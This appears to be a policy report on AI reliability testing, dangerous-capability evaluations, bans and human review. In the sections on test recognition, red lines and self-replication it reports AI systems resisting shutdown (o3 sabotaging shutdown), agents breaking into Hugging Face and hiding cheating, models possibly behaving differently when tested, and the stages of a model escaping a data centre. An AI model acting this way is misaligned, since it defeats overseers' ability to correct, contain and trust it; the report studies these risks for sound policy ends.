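A chatbot is harder to validate, because its usefulness depends on what people type and what they do with the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues therefore ran a randomised trial, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on what each patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would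 normally use at home, such as a search engine.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the fourth group at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions.

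The transcripts help to explain this. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because users had left out important symptoms. Even when a model mentioned one, many users did not include it in their final answer. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and users were poor at identifying the correct ones. In one case, two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

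Tests without real people would not have predicted these results. The models' scores on medical exam questions had little relation to how well people did when using them. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients did better than real people did. One limit of the trial is that participants were acting out an illness, and someone in real pain might describe it more carefully. The three models are also old by now, and newer ones may ask better questions. A better exam score would not establish that, so a regulator would need another trial with real people.

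Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made some of the agents' tools fail. In these tests, newer models were much more accurate than older ones but only a little more reliable. Most models coped well when a tool failed, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded a request.

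The newer models were better at judging how often they would be right overall, but they were not noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong on the general assistant tasks. A nurse would care more about the second ability, because she could use it to decide which answers to check.

Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks, with one software set-up for each, which is a narrow basis for conclusions about the whole industry. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the judge. Rabanser and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether agents had broken rules, which adds another source of error.

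They suggest that organisations should set minimum reliability scores before letting an agent work unsupervised. But they did not test deliberate attacks, and they note that an agent could be consistent and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user does not share. Their tests could not replace dangerous-capability evaluations, and they do not present them as a replacement.

### What proof of reliability costs

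By the rule of thumb from the triage example, a tester needs about 30,000 cases without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If the system fails once, the tester needs about 47,000 cases. A hospital that sees 20 critically ill patients a day would need just over four years to collect 30,000 cases.

Other industries aim for much higher reliability. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the same rule, proving through testing alone that an aircraft meets this target would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aviation engineers therefore also analyse how each part might fail and what would happen next. Nobody yet knows how to do this with much confidence for a large language model.

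Updates make the problem worse because thirty thousand successes are evidence only about the version that achieved them. If the developer changes the model after two years, the count, strictly speaking, goes back to zero. The new version may be better on average and still fail in some rare case that the old one handled correctly.

How much this matters depends on the product. A triage model works from patient records, so its maker can run the old records through the new version overnight and review every patient whose score has changed. This is much harder with a chatbot, because a different reply leads the patient to type something different, so the old conversation can't test the new version beyond the first exchange. Bean and colleagues' results suggest that simulated patients would be a poor substitute for real ones.

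Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* proposes a cheaper alternative to a longer review before sale. For devices that adapt to new data, manufacturers would periodically repeat the tests they had used to get approval, and could test less often if the results stayed stable. For devices that can give different answers to the same question because of how they work, such as those built on language models, hospitals would pool records of errors and other warning signs. The scheme relies on voluntary cooperation.

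Repeating an old test is a good way to detect changes in the software, but it will not detect changes in the patients. Paragon would let hospitals add their own data, which helps detect those. A manufacturer that knows the test cases can also tune the product to pass them, so someone else should hold at least some of the cases.

A hospital could instead refuse all updates, but it would also miss the improvements. Hospitals that still used Epic's first sepsis model in 2025 had a stable product that was worse than its replacement.

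### Testing whether a model can do harm

Showing that a model is dangerous can take only one run, because a single success proves that it can do the harmful task. Failures prove much less. If a model fails ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. That upper limit applies only to the way the tester asked, and an attacker may find a way that works more often.

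The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether models can take over a simulated company network, which requires completing a 32-step attack. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos had completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which is often enough for an attacker who can try again.

Reliability critics have a partial reply, because a long attack has more chances to fail. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time, and has only one try at each, would complete all 32 steps in about 0.08% of attempts. With up to five tries at each step, it would complete the attack 99% of the time. Success therefore depends heavily on whether the model can retry a failed step, and on a real network a failure might set off an alarm. The institute's network had no active defenders, so its result is stronger evidence about poorly defended companies than about well-defended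 ones.

A test on a computer also cannot establish whether a chatbot could help a beginner do physical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied this by applying the design of a clinical trial to a catastrophic risk. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use it with leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models did not have the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

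Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus and had a fully equipped laboratory, but nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource.

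There were also signs that the models helped. The group that used them had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group, but this difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People with language models were also more likely to reach each intermediate step, with few exceptions. After the trial, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that the models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

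Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the results are consistent with the models having more than doubled the chance of success or having cut it by three quarters. The trial also measured how beginners did on average, while a catastrophe might need only one capable group with some training. But real attackers would have to find a laboratory and materials without attracting attention, and work with something far more dangerous.

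The design still has a large advantage over a written exam. The trial compared people who had language models with people who had only the internet, so it measured marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. But the process was slow. The results appeared six months after the trial ended and describe the models of mid-2025. A regulator who required a trial like this before every release would either delay new models by many months or get the results too late.

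Both trials found that people get much less out of language models than one would expect from the models' test scores. A reliability critic can reasonably see this as a warning about medical chatbots and as some reassurance about biological weapons. But the two cases differ in how many attempts people get. Someone with a sudden severe headache may have only one chance to get the right advice. Hong and colleagues let participants try each task as often as they liked, and an attacker might keep trying for years.

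### Who runs the tests and who sees the results

Both kinds of test are less informative if a model behaves differently when it is being tested. In one OpenAI training run, the rate at which a model showed signs of recognising a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that recognises a test might follow the rules only during the test, or do badly on purpose to hide what it can do. The figures are a reason to be less confident in a good result, although they do not show that this model did either.

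A hospital can partly avoid this problem by running software on real patients without acting on its output, as the four health systems did with Epic's old model. The test conditions otherwise match normal use. Nobody can responsibly test an attack on the electricity grid this way. Even a simulation carries some risk. During an internal test, an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face.

Developers also do much of the testing themselves. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has only voluntary agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. METR is independent and publishes its findings, but it depends on developers for early access to models and accepts free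 computing power from them. OpenAI and Google also gave computing credits to Rabanser and colleagues, though this does not seem to have softened their findings. Hatheway wants universities and non-profits to have their own computing power and steady funding for this work.

Outsiders can test performance in a domain more easily than they can test for dangerous capabilities. A hospital can compare a seller's claims with its own patient records, as Michigan Medicine did. A researcher who wants to test an unreleased frontier model needs the developer's permission, unless the law provides another way to get access. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, doubts that access would be enough. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports his view that outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

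Keeping a test secret also prevents the public scrutiny that helps people find its mistakes. *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (Mullick, 2026) reports that President Trump's order of June 2026 created classified benchmarks for advanced models. There are good reasons to keep the questions secret, since publishing them could help attackers and let developers train their models on the answers. But in the customer-service test that Rabanser and colleagues used, other researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks, including wrong answer keys. When Rabanser and colleagues left these tasks out, the models looked both more accurate and better at judging their own accuracy.

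If a classified test had as many errors, the government might pass a dangerous model or hold back a safe one, and outsiders would have no way to tell. The government could reduce this risk by publishing its methods and letting outside experts with security clearances check the questions.

### Which tests the law requires

American and European laws require less testing than either group would like, and they often let the developer choose the test.

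| Rule | Kind of test | What the company must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Dangerous capabilities | Evaluate the model, including with adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave | Now |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Domain performance | Reach a suitable level of accuracy and complete a conformity assessment | From December 2027 for the listed uses |
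| FDA rules for medical devices | Domain performance | Show that the device is safe and effective, or substantially equivalent to one already on sale | Now, with exceptions for some software that advises professionals |
| California's SB 53 | Dangerous capabilities | Publish a safety framework and disclose evidence about risks | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Dangerous capabilities | Publish a framework that covers risk assessment and third-party evaluation | From 1 January 2027 |
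| Colorado's SB 26-189 | No specific test | Document known limitations and tell business customers about important updates | From 1 January 2027, unless the courts delay it |

The EU requires developers to test models with systemic risk, though they can run the tests themselves. This is the clearest legal requirement for dangerous-capability testing in the table. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules* (Mills, 2026).

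California gives developers more freedom. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that SB 53 relies on companies to design their own ways of managing risk and disclose the evidence behind them, while the government can check their claims. Singer, Bateman and colleagues argue that this will produce evidence for later laws. This is a sensible way to start when nobody knows which tests work best, but it also lets a company choose tests it expects to pass.

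National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that New York requires only large developers to have a detailed framework. The state has also set up a centre at Binghamton University that will independently evaluate advanced systems and help review the companies' frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. These checks could make it harder for a company to rely on weak tests.

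Colorado's law deals with updates more directly than with testing. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that a developer must notify the businesses that use its system of any material change to it. An employer using a hiring tool would therefore learn that the tool had changed but would have to find out for itself whether the new version still worked.

At the federal level, testing frontier models for dangerous capabilities is still voluntary. The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to the most powerful models before release and again after any substantial modification. The agency would have 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for capabilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Regulators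 would still have to decide which modifications are substantial.

None of these rules would require a company to run a trial like Bean and colleagues' before releasing a chatbot to the public, unless it markets the chatbot as a medical device. But surveys cited by Bean and colleagues suggest that one in six American adults already asks a chatbot about health at least once a month.

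## Bans on uses and bans on capabilities

A use ban prohibits applying AI to a named purpose. For example, a school in the EU may not use AI to judge from pupils' faces whether they are unhappy, regardless of how the software works or how little computing went into it. A use ban mainly binds whoever deploys the system, although legislators often extend it to companies that sell a system for the forbidden purpose. A red line is a ban on AI having or exercising a named dangerous capability, such as copying itself onto other computers, regardless of what anyone wants the capability for. It mainly binds the developer, who can break it before the model has any users.

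Reliability critics mostly want use bans, while catastrophic-risk advocates mostly want red lines. Legislators have passed many use bans but almost no red lines, so we can judge use bans partly by their results but have to judge red lines mostly by their wording.

### Uses that Europe forbids

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. It prohibits eight practices:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways likely to cause significant harm
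- exploiting their age, disability or poverty to the same effect
- social scoring, where an organisation rates people by their behaviour or character and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting, or worse than their conduct deserves
- predicting that someone will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or personality traits
- scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
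- inferring emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer someone's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexuality
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as the search for a missing child

Small differences in wording change what the bans cover. Because of the word "solely", police can use a crime-prediction tool if officers also rely on facts about what the suspect did. Under the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, the emotion ban prohibits a call centre from using voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but not its customers'. The ban also does not cover software that infers employees' moods from their emails, because text is not biometric data. Data protection law may still forbid both of these uses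 outside the ban.

National authorities have been able to fine offenders since August 2025, by up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but several governments were late in choosing an authority. The clearest penalties for such practices come from older data protection law. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints over software that guessed customers' emotions from recorded calls. A use ban works best against an organisation with premises and staff in the country. In 2024 the Dutch authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for its database of scraped faces, but the American company has no office in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

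The Digital Omnibus adds bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented, effective 2 December 2026. Pressure for such a ban grew after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to produce sexualised images of real women and children around the start of 2026. In the US, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a House bill against AI-generated child sexual abuse images. The bill had not moved beyond its introduction by June.

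Banning a purpose is enough to stop an app that advertises undressing people in photographs. A general image generator has no such purpose, but it may produce the same picture for anyone who asks. To prevent that, a law has to require the developer to build in safeguards. Such a law begins to resemble a red line, because it regulates what users can make the model do.

### Therapists and companions

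In August 2025 Illinois banned AI therapy. Only a licensed professional may provide or advertise therapy in the state, and the professional may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan if the professional reviews and approves it, and it may help with scheduling, billing and notes. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. The law exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that does not claim to be therapy.

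Companies responded quickly. The app Earkick stopped calling its chatbot an "empathetic AI counselor" and began calling it a "chatbot for self care". The makers of Ash, a mental health chatbot, blocked users in Illinois and told them that the law had banned apps like theirs while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. They have an interest in saying so, but they are right about the gap. A lonely person in Illinois can still confide in a general-purpose chatbot whose developer never mentions therapy, and that chatbot may be less suited to the job than the app it replaces.

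Proposed limits on companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner, depend on who uses them as well as what they are for. In October 2025 Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would forbid companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18 and require them to check users' ages. California's legislature instead passed AB 1064, which would have let companies offer companions to children only if the chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm, violence, drug use and other dangers. Governor Newsom vetoed it because he thought it might amount to a complete ban for minors. He signed a milder law, SB 243, which requires companies to tell minors that they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to keep sexual material from them.

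Newsom's objection to AB 1064 was reasonable. Nobody can check every conversation a language model might have, so no developer could be sure of meeting the bill's standard. A rule about one group of users had become a rule about what a model is capable of, and proving compliance would raise the same problems as it does for a red line.

### Bans that should outlast better technology

Some of these bans rest on the claim that the systems do not work. Such a ban should include a way to lift it once a product is shown to be reliable. Illinois legislators worried, with good reason, that chatbots would give vulnerable people bad advice. But in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Heinz, Mackin and colleagues tested Therabot, a chatbot built for the purpose, on 210 adults. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by 51% on average, a much larger drop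 than among people on a waiting list. The researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial is weaker evidence about an unsupervised app. Still, the Illinois law seems to provide no way to lift the ban for a chatbot that operates without a therapist, even if it is shown to be reliable.

The objections to social scoring and to police use of facial recognition at protests get stronger as the technology improves. A government that scored its citizens with perfect accuracy would be more oppressive than one that made mistakes, and the same is true of police who could identify every face at a protest. Raji and colleagues' advice to ask first whether a product works is therefore little help in these cases.

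Europe's AI Act bans emotion recognition at work and in schools, partly because of its limited reliability. The Act's preamble notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. A 2019 review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when they are angry. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power between employers and workers. Software that read emotions perfectly would remove the objection about reliability, but it would also let an employer find out which workers resented their manager. Companion chatbots raise a similar worry, since a child may come to depend on one because it is good company.

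### Red lines in three statements

In March 2024, at a meeting in Beijing of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Chinese and Western scientists including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao agreed on five red lines. No AI system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions to unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction
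- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

Some of these lines forbid an ability and others forbid an action. A developer can break a rule against an ability even if the model has never used it. A rule against an action is easier to apply, but it is broken only once the model has acted.

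The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people endorsed it, according to CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*. CADE's *Global initiative calls for binding AI red lines by 2026* lists Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba among them. The organisers left the choice of red lines to governments but gave examples of both uses, such as mass surveillance and the control of nuclear weapons, and capabilities, such as self-replication. The campaign could therefore appeal to people on both sides of this debate.

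By late November 2026, governments had announced no such agreement. The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, where Partnership on AI (2026) launched a project to track responsible AI, but the dialogue cannot bind anyone. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). His summit with Xi Jinping that week led to further talks on AI but no agreed limits. An enforceable treaty by the end of December now looks extremely unlikely.

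The superintelligence statement, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, is shorter and more drastic. Its signatories wanted to prohibit the development of superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it "safely and controllably", according to the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of another bill from Senator Bernie Sanders. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Russell said it was not really a ban, since it only asked for adequate safety measures first. A developer might see little difference from a ban, because nobody knows how to produce such a consensus, and a small group of dissenting scientists might be able to prevent one.

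### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, have tried to put a similar ban into American law. They announced their bill on 3 September 2026, before releasing its full text, and introduced it three weeks later. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the announcement cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

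The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would also pause development of every system trained with 10²⁵ operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After the pause, companies would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI, and would have to submit plans before development and get approval before release. The 10²⁵ figure matches the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

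The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence during those three weeks. Their first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The later version, quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

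This wording is narrower, but it still does not specify which humans to compare an AI with. A frontier chatbot can probably answer questions about chemistry, tax law and medieval history better than an average adult, so by that standard it might already exceed human performance in most domains. It might not if the comparison is with a specialist in each field. Nobody can safely test decisively whether an AI could destroy humanity, so officials would have to rely on weaker evidence to apply that clause.

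The ban on precursor characteristics would have more immediate effects. According to the bill's text, as quoted in Reason's opinion piece against it, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a precursor is any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the bill lists six. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one of them, inside a company or outside it. By contrast, Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* counts a system as superintelligent only if it has, or could easily be modified to have, all the traits on its list.

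The table lists six traits that Reason, Roll Call and Crowell & Moring attribute to the bill, with some evidence about existing systems. The evidence on shutdown comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous behaviour. In 2025 Palisade told OpenAI's model o3 to let itself be switched off, and o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs.

| Trait | Evidence from existing systems | Does any system have it? |
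|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | METR found Anthropic's models improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI | Probably |
| Entering secured systems without permission | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Yes |
| Deceiving humans | The same agents tried to hide their cheating | Yes, on most readings |
| Continuing to run when someone tries to stop it | Palisade's shutdown test | In a staged test |
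| Helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Hong and colleagues' trial with beginners was inconclusive, and tested laboratory work rather than design | Unclear |
| Modifying its own functions | Some agents can rewrite their own instructions and tools | Depends on what counts as a function |

The sponsors seem to agree that existing models have some of these traits. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes models that hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. Reason treats this as an embarrassment, but Casar said that the bill would "immediately halt" some dangerous capabilities, so he may want it to cover existing models. Although the bill's title refers to a future technology, the bill would in practice outlaw some of the most capable models already in use.

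A developer might hope to keep its product by removing the forbidden capability under the new department's supervision. That would be difficult with hacking, because a model needs much the same skills to find and fix software flaws as it does to exploit them. Mozilla used Anthropic's Mythos to repair its browser, but under a strict reading of the bill, Mythos would have been illegal to possess.

The vague wording matters more because the penalties are severe. An engineer could reasonably wonder whether a tool that speeds up research by 30% accelerates it "greatly". Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty". According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

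Some current employees of AI companies support the bill anyway. One of them, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI, said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026)). But catastrophic-risk advocates are not unanimous. Roll Call reports that the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

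The bill will lapse with the current Congress in January. Casar also talks of a "skinny bill" that would deal only with recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and he hopes some Republicans will support it. Crowell & Moring expect Representative Ro Khanna to propose a ban on models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. But the phrase "recursive self-improvement" appears only once in Sanders and Casar's bill, without a definition, and a narrower law would need to define it. AI already writes much of the code at the companies that build it, so legislators would have to decide how much human involvement makes this acceptable. Trump, who has said he will encourage superintelligence, would probably veto such a law.

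### Inspecting a clinic and a model

Suppose clients of an Illinois clinic can message a "care assistant" between sessions, and someone complains that the assistant is a chatbot. An inspector from the state department that licenses therapists could sign up as a client and describe a panic attack. If a sympathetic 300-word reply arrives within two seconds, a therapist can't have written it. The inspector could also ask for the clinic's software contracts and interview its staff, who may talk rather than risk their licences.

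Some violations would be harder to prove. Session records are confidential, so the inspector might need clients' consent or a court order to read them. A therapist who privately asks a chatbot for a treatment plan and copies it out by hand may leave no trace at the clinic. But licensing inspectors ordinarily face such problems, since they already have to investigate therapists for things that happen in private.

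To test whether a model can replicate itself, an inspector must first define replication. In December 2024 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had already crossed this red line. They gave each model software tools and a computer that held the model's own files, then told it to make a copy. Meta's Llama model produced a separate working copy in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen model did so in nine.

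The UK AI Security Institute set a harder test, called RepliBench, in 2025. Its researchers reasoned that a model escaping from a developer would have to obtain its own parameters, money and computing power, install a copy of itself, and keep the copy running while people tried to remove it. They wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups to cover these stages. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the groups. It struggled with some of the rest, such as passing a cloud company's identity checks, and the institute concluded that models were not yet a credible threat. Later models are much more capable, but the disagreement was mostly about whether replication means copying files within one computer, which is easy, or escaping from a guarded data centre, which is much harder.

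Compliance with the Beijing wording would be hard to test. It bans models that can replicate without human approval, but an inspector who tells a model to copy itself has approved the copy, so she would have to infer what the model could do unprompted. She would also need the developer's cooperation, skilled staff, and a sealed network in case the test succeeded. A failed attempt would be only weak evidence that the model can't replicate, since it might succeed with better tools or more attempts. A workable law would therefore have to specify the starting conditions, tools and number of attempts, and update these specifications often.

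An inspector can close a clinic after the first complaint, before it harms many more people. But the first real violation of a ban on AI self-replication may be the event the law was meant to prevent, so catastrophic-risk advocates want the ban to take effect earlier, even though the evidence is weaker then.

### The case against each kind of ban

Catastrophic-risk advocates object that a use ban leaves the capable model available. Attacking a power grid is already a crime, so someone willing to do it is unlikely to be deterred by a second law against doing it with AI. A use ban helps even less against loss of control, since there may be no human user with a forbidden purpose. These are good objections to relying on use bans to prevent catastrophe, but not to banning certain uses by employers and schools, which usually try to obey the law.

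Reliability critics can answer that a government could perfectly enforce all five red lines in the Beijing statement without reducing present harms. Software that wrongly marks a job applicant as dishonest cannot replicate itself or build a weapon, and Idaho's benefits formula would not have crossed any of the lines.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, which depends on what people connect it to and let it do. They would rather limit that power than the capability. This makes sense for a hospital deciding whether its software may change prescriptions, but it is less reassuring when a system can escape its restrictions on its own, as OpenAI's did.

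Critics who agree that AI is unreliable have disagreed about whether to sign such statements. Gary Marcus signed the 2023 pause letter but not the statement on extinction two months later. He told AFP that he was not very concerned about extinction, at least for now, because the scenarios were not concrete. Gebru, Bender and their co-authors rejected the pause letter for directing attention to imagined risks. But Gebru also opposes the project that the superintelligence statement would prohibit. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), she and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, so researchers should build systems for defined tasks instead. Like other reliability critics, she reasons that engineers must know what a product is for before they can show that it is safe.

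Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a ban on superintelligence is needed, but they share part of the worry about recursive self-improvement. In November 2025 they published a list of points on which they agree with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself and people lose control. Both sides thought that a secret "intelligence explosion" would be bad and that governments should watch for one. That could justify requiring developers to report how much of their research AI is doing, a far smaller demand than making it a crime to possess the model.

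## Mandatory human review

Legislators often require human review when a use of AI worries them but they do not want to ban it. A person must examine the AI system's decision and be able to change it. Illinois, for example, requires human review of treatment plans that AI drafts for therapists. The requirement appeals to people who distrust AI, because someone with common sense looks at each case, and to companies that sell AI, because they can keep selling it.

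How much mandatory human review protects people depends on who reviews the AI's output, what information they see, how much time they have, and whether they can overturn the result.

### What four laws ask of a reviewer

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, a contract makes the automated decision necessary, or a law authorises it. Even then, the organisation must protect the person's rights, which may mean letting them ask for a human to step in.

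The word "solely" creates a loophole in the rule. If a bank employee glances at an automated refusal and clicks to confirm it, the bank can argue that a person decided. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

The AI Act requires a company that builds a high-risk system to make sure the people who oversee it can interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar (European Commission, *Article 14*). The design must also help them "to remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties start in December 2027 for the high-risk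 uses listed in the Act.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is much more specific. It covers health insurers' decisions about whether a patient needs the care a doctor has requested. The law's text, listed in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 1120* (2024), bars software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide what is medically necessary. The insurer must give the patient's doctor the name and direct telephone number of the person responsible for a refusal.

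On 30 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect in July 2027. The final text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system must direct a human to corroborate the decision. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the law does not define "primarily relies", but in a dispute over such a decision, an employer that used a system must prove either that it did not primarily rely on it or that it followed the rules. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, and a court can also award damages.

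Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in 2025 that would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). In June 2026 the new bill still required an "independent investigation" by a human reviewer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The legislature then eased this requirement, and the final law lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it.

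The committee's analysis mentions a company whose AI cameras in delivery vans penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. The law seems to allow a reviewer either to read only the system's log of unsafe events or to watch the video. A reviewer who reads only the log might confirm the penalty, while one who watches the video would see the other car.

| Law | Who reviews | What they see | How long they have | Can they overturn the result? |
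|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone at the organisation, with no stated qualifications | Not specified | Not specified | Implied by a right to contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Someone with competence, training and authority | The output, with tools for interpreting it | Not specified | Yes, and they can stop the system |
| California's SB 1120 | A licensed professional competent in the clinical issues | The doctor's recommendation, the patient's history and individual circumstances | For care not yet given or under way, at most five business days, or 72 hours if urgent | Yes, because the professional makes the decision |
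| California's SB 947 | Any human the employer directs | The system's data, or other evidence such as personnel files | Not specified | Yes, because the employer may not use output that the reviewer rejects |

None of these laws sets a minimum time for a review. SB 1120's deadlines protect patients from delay, and an insurer could meet them by having a doctor glance at each file. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report.

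### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

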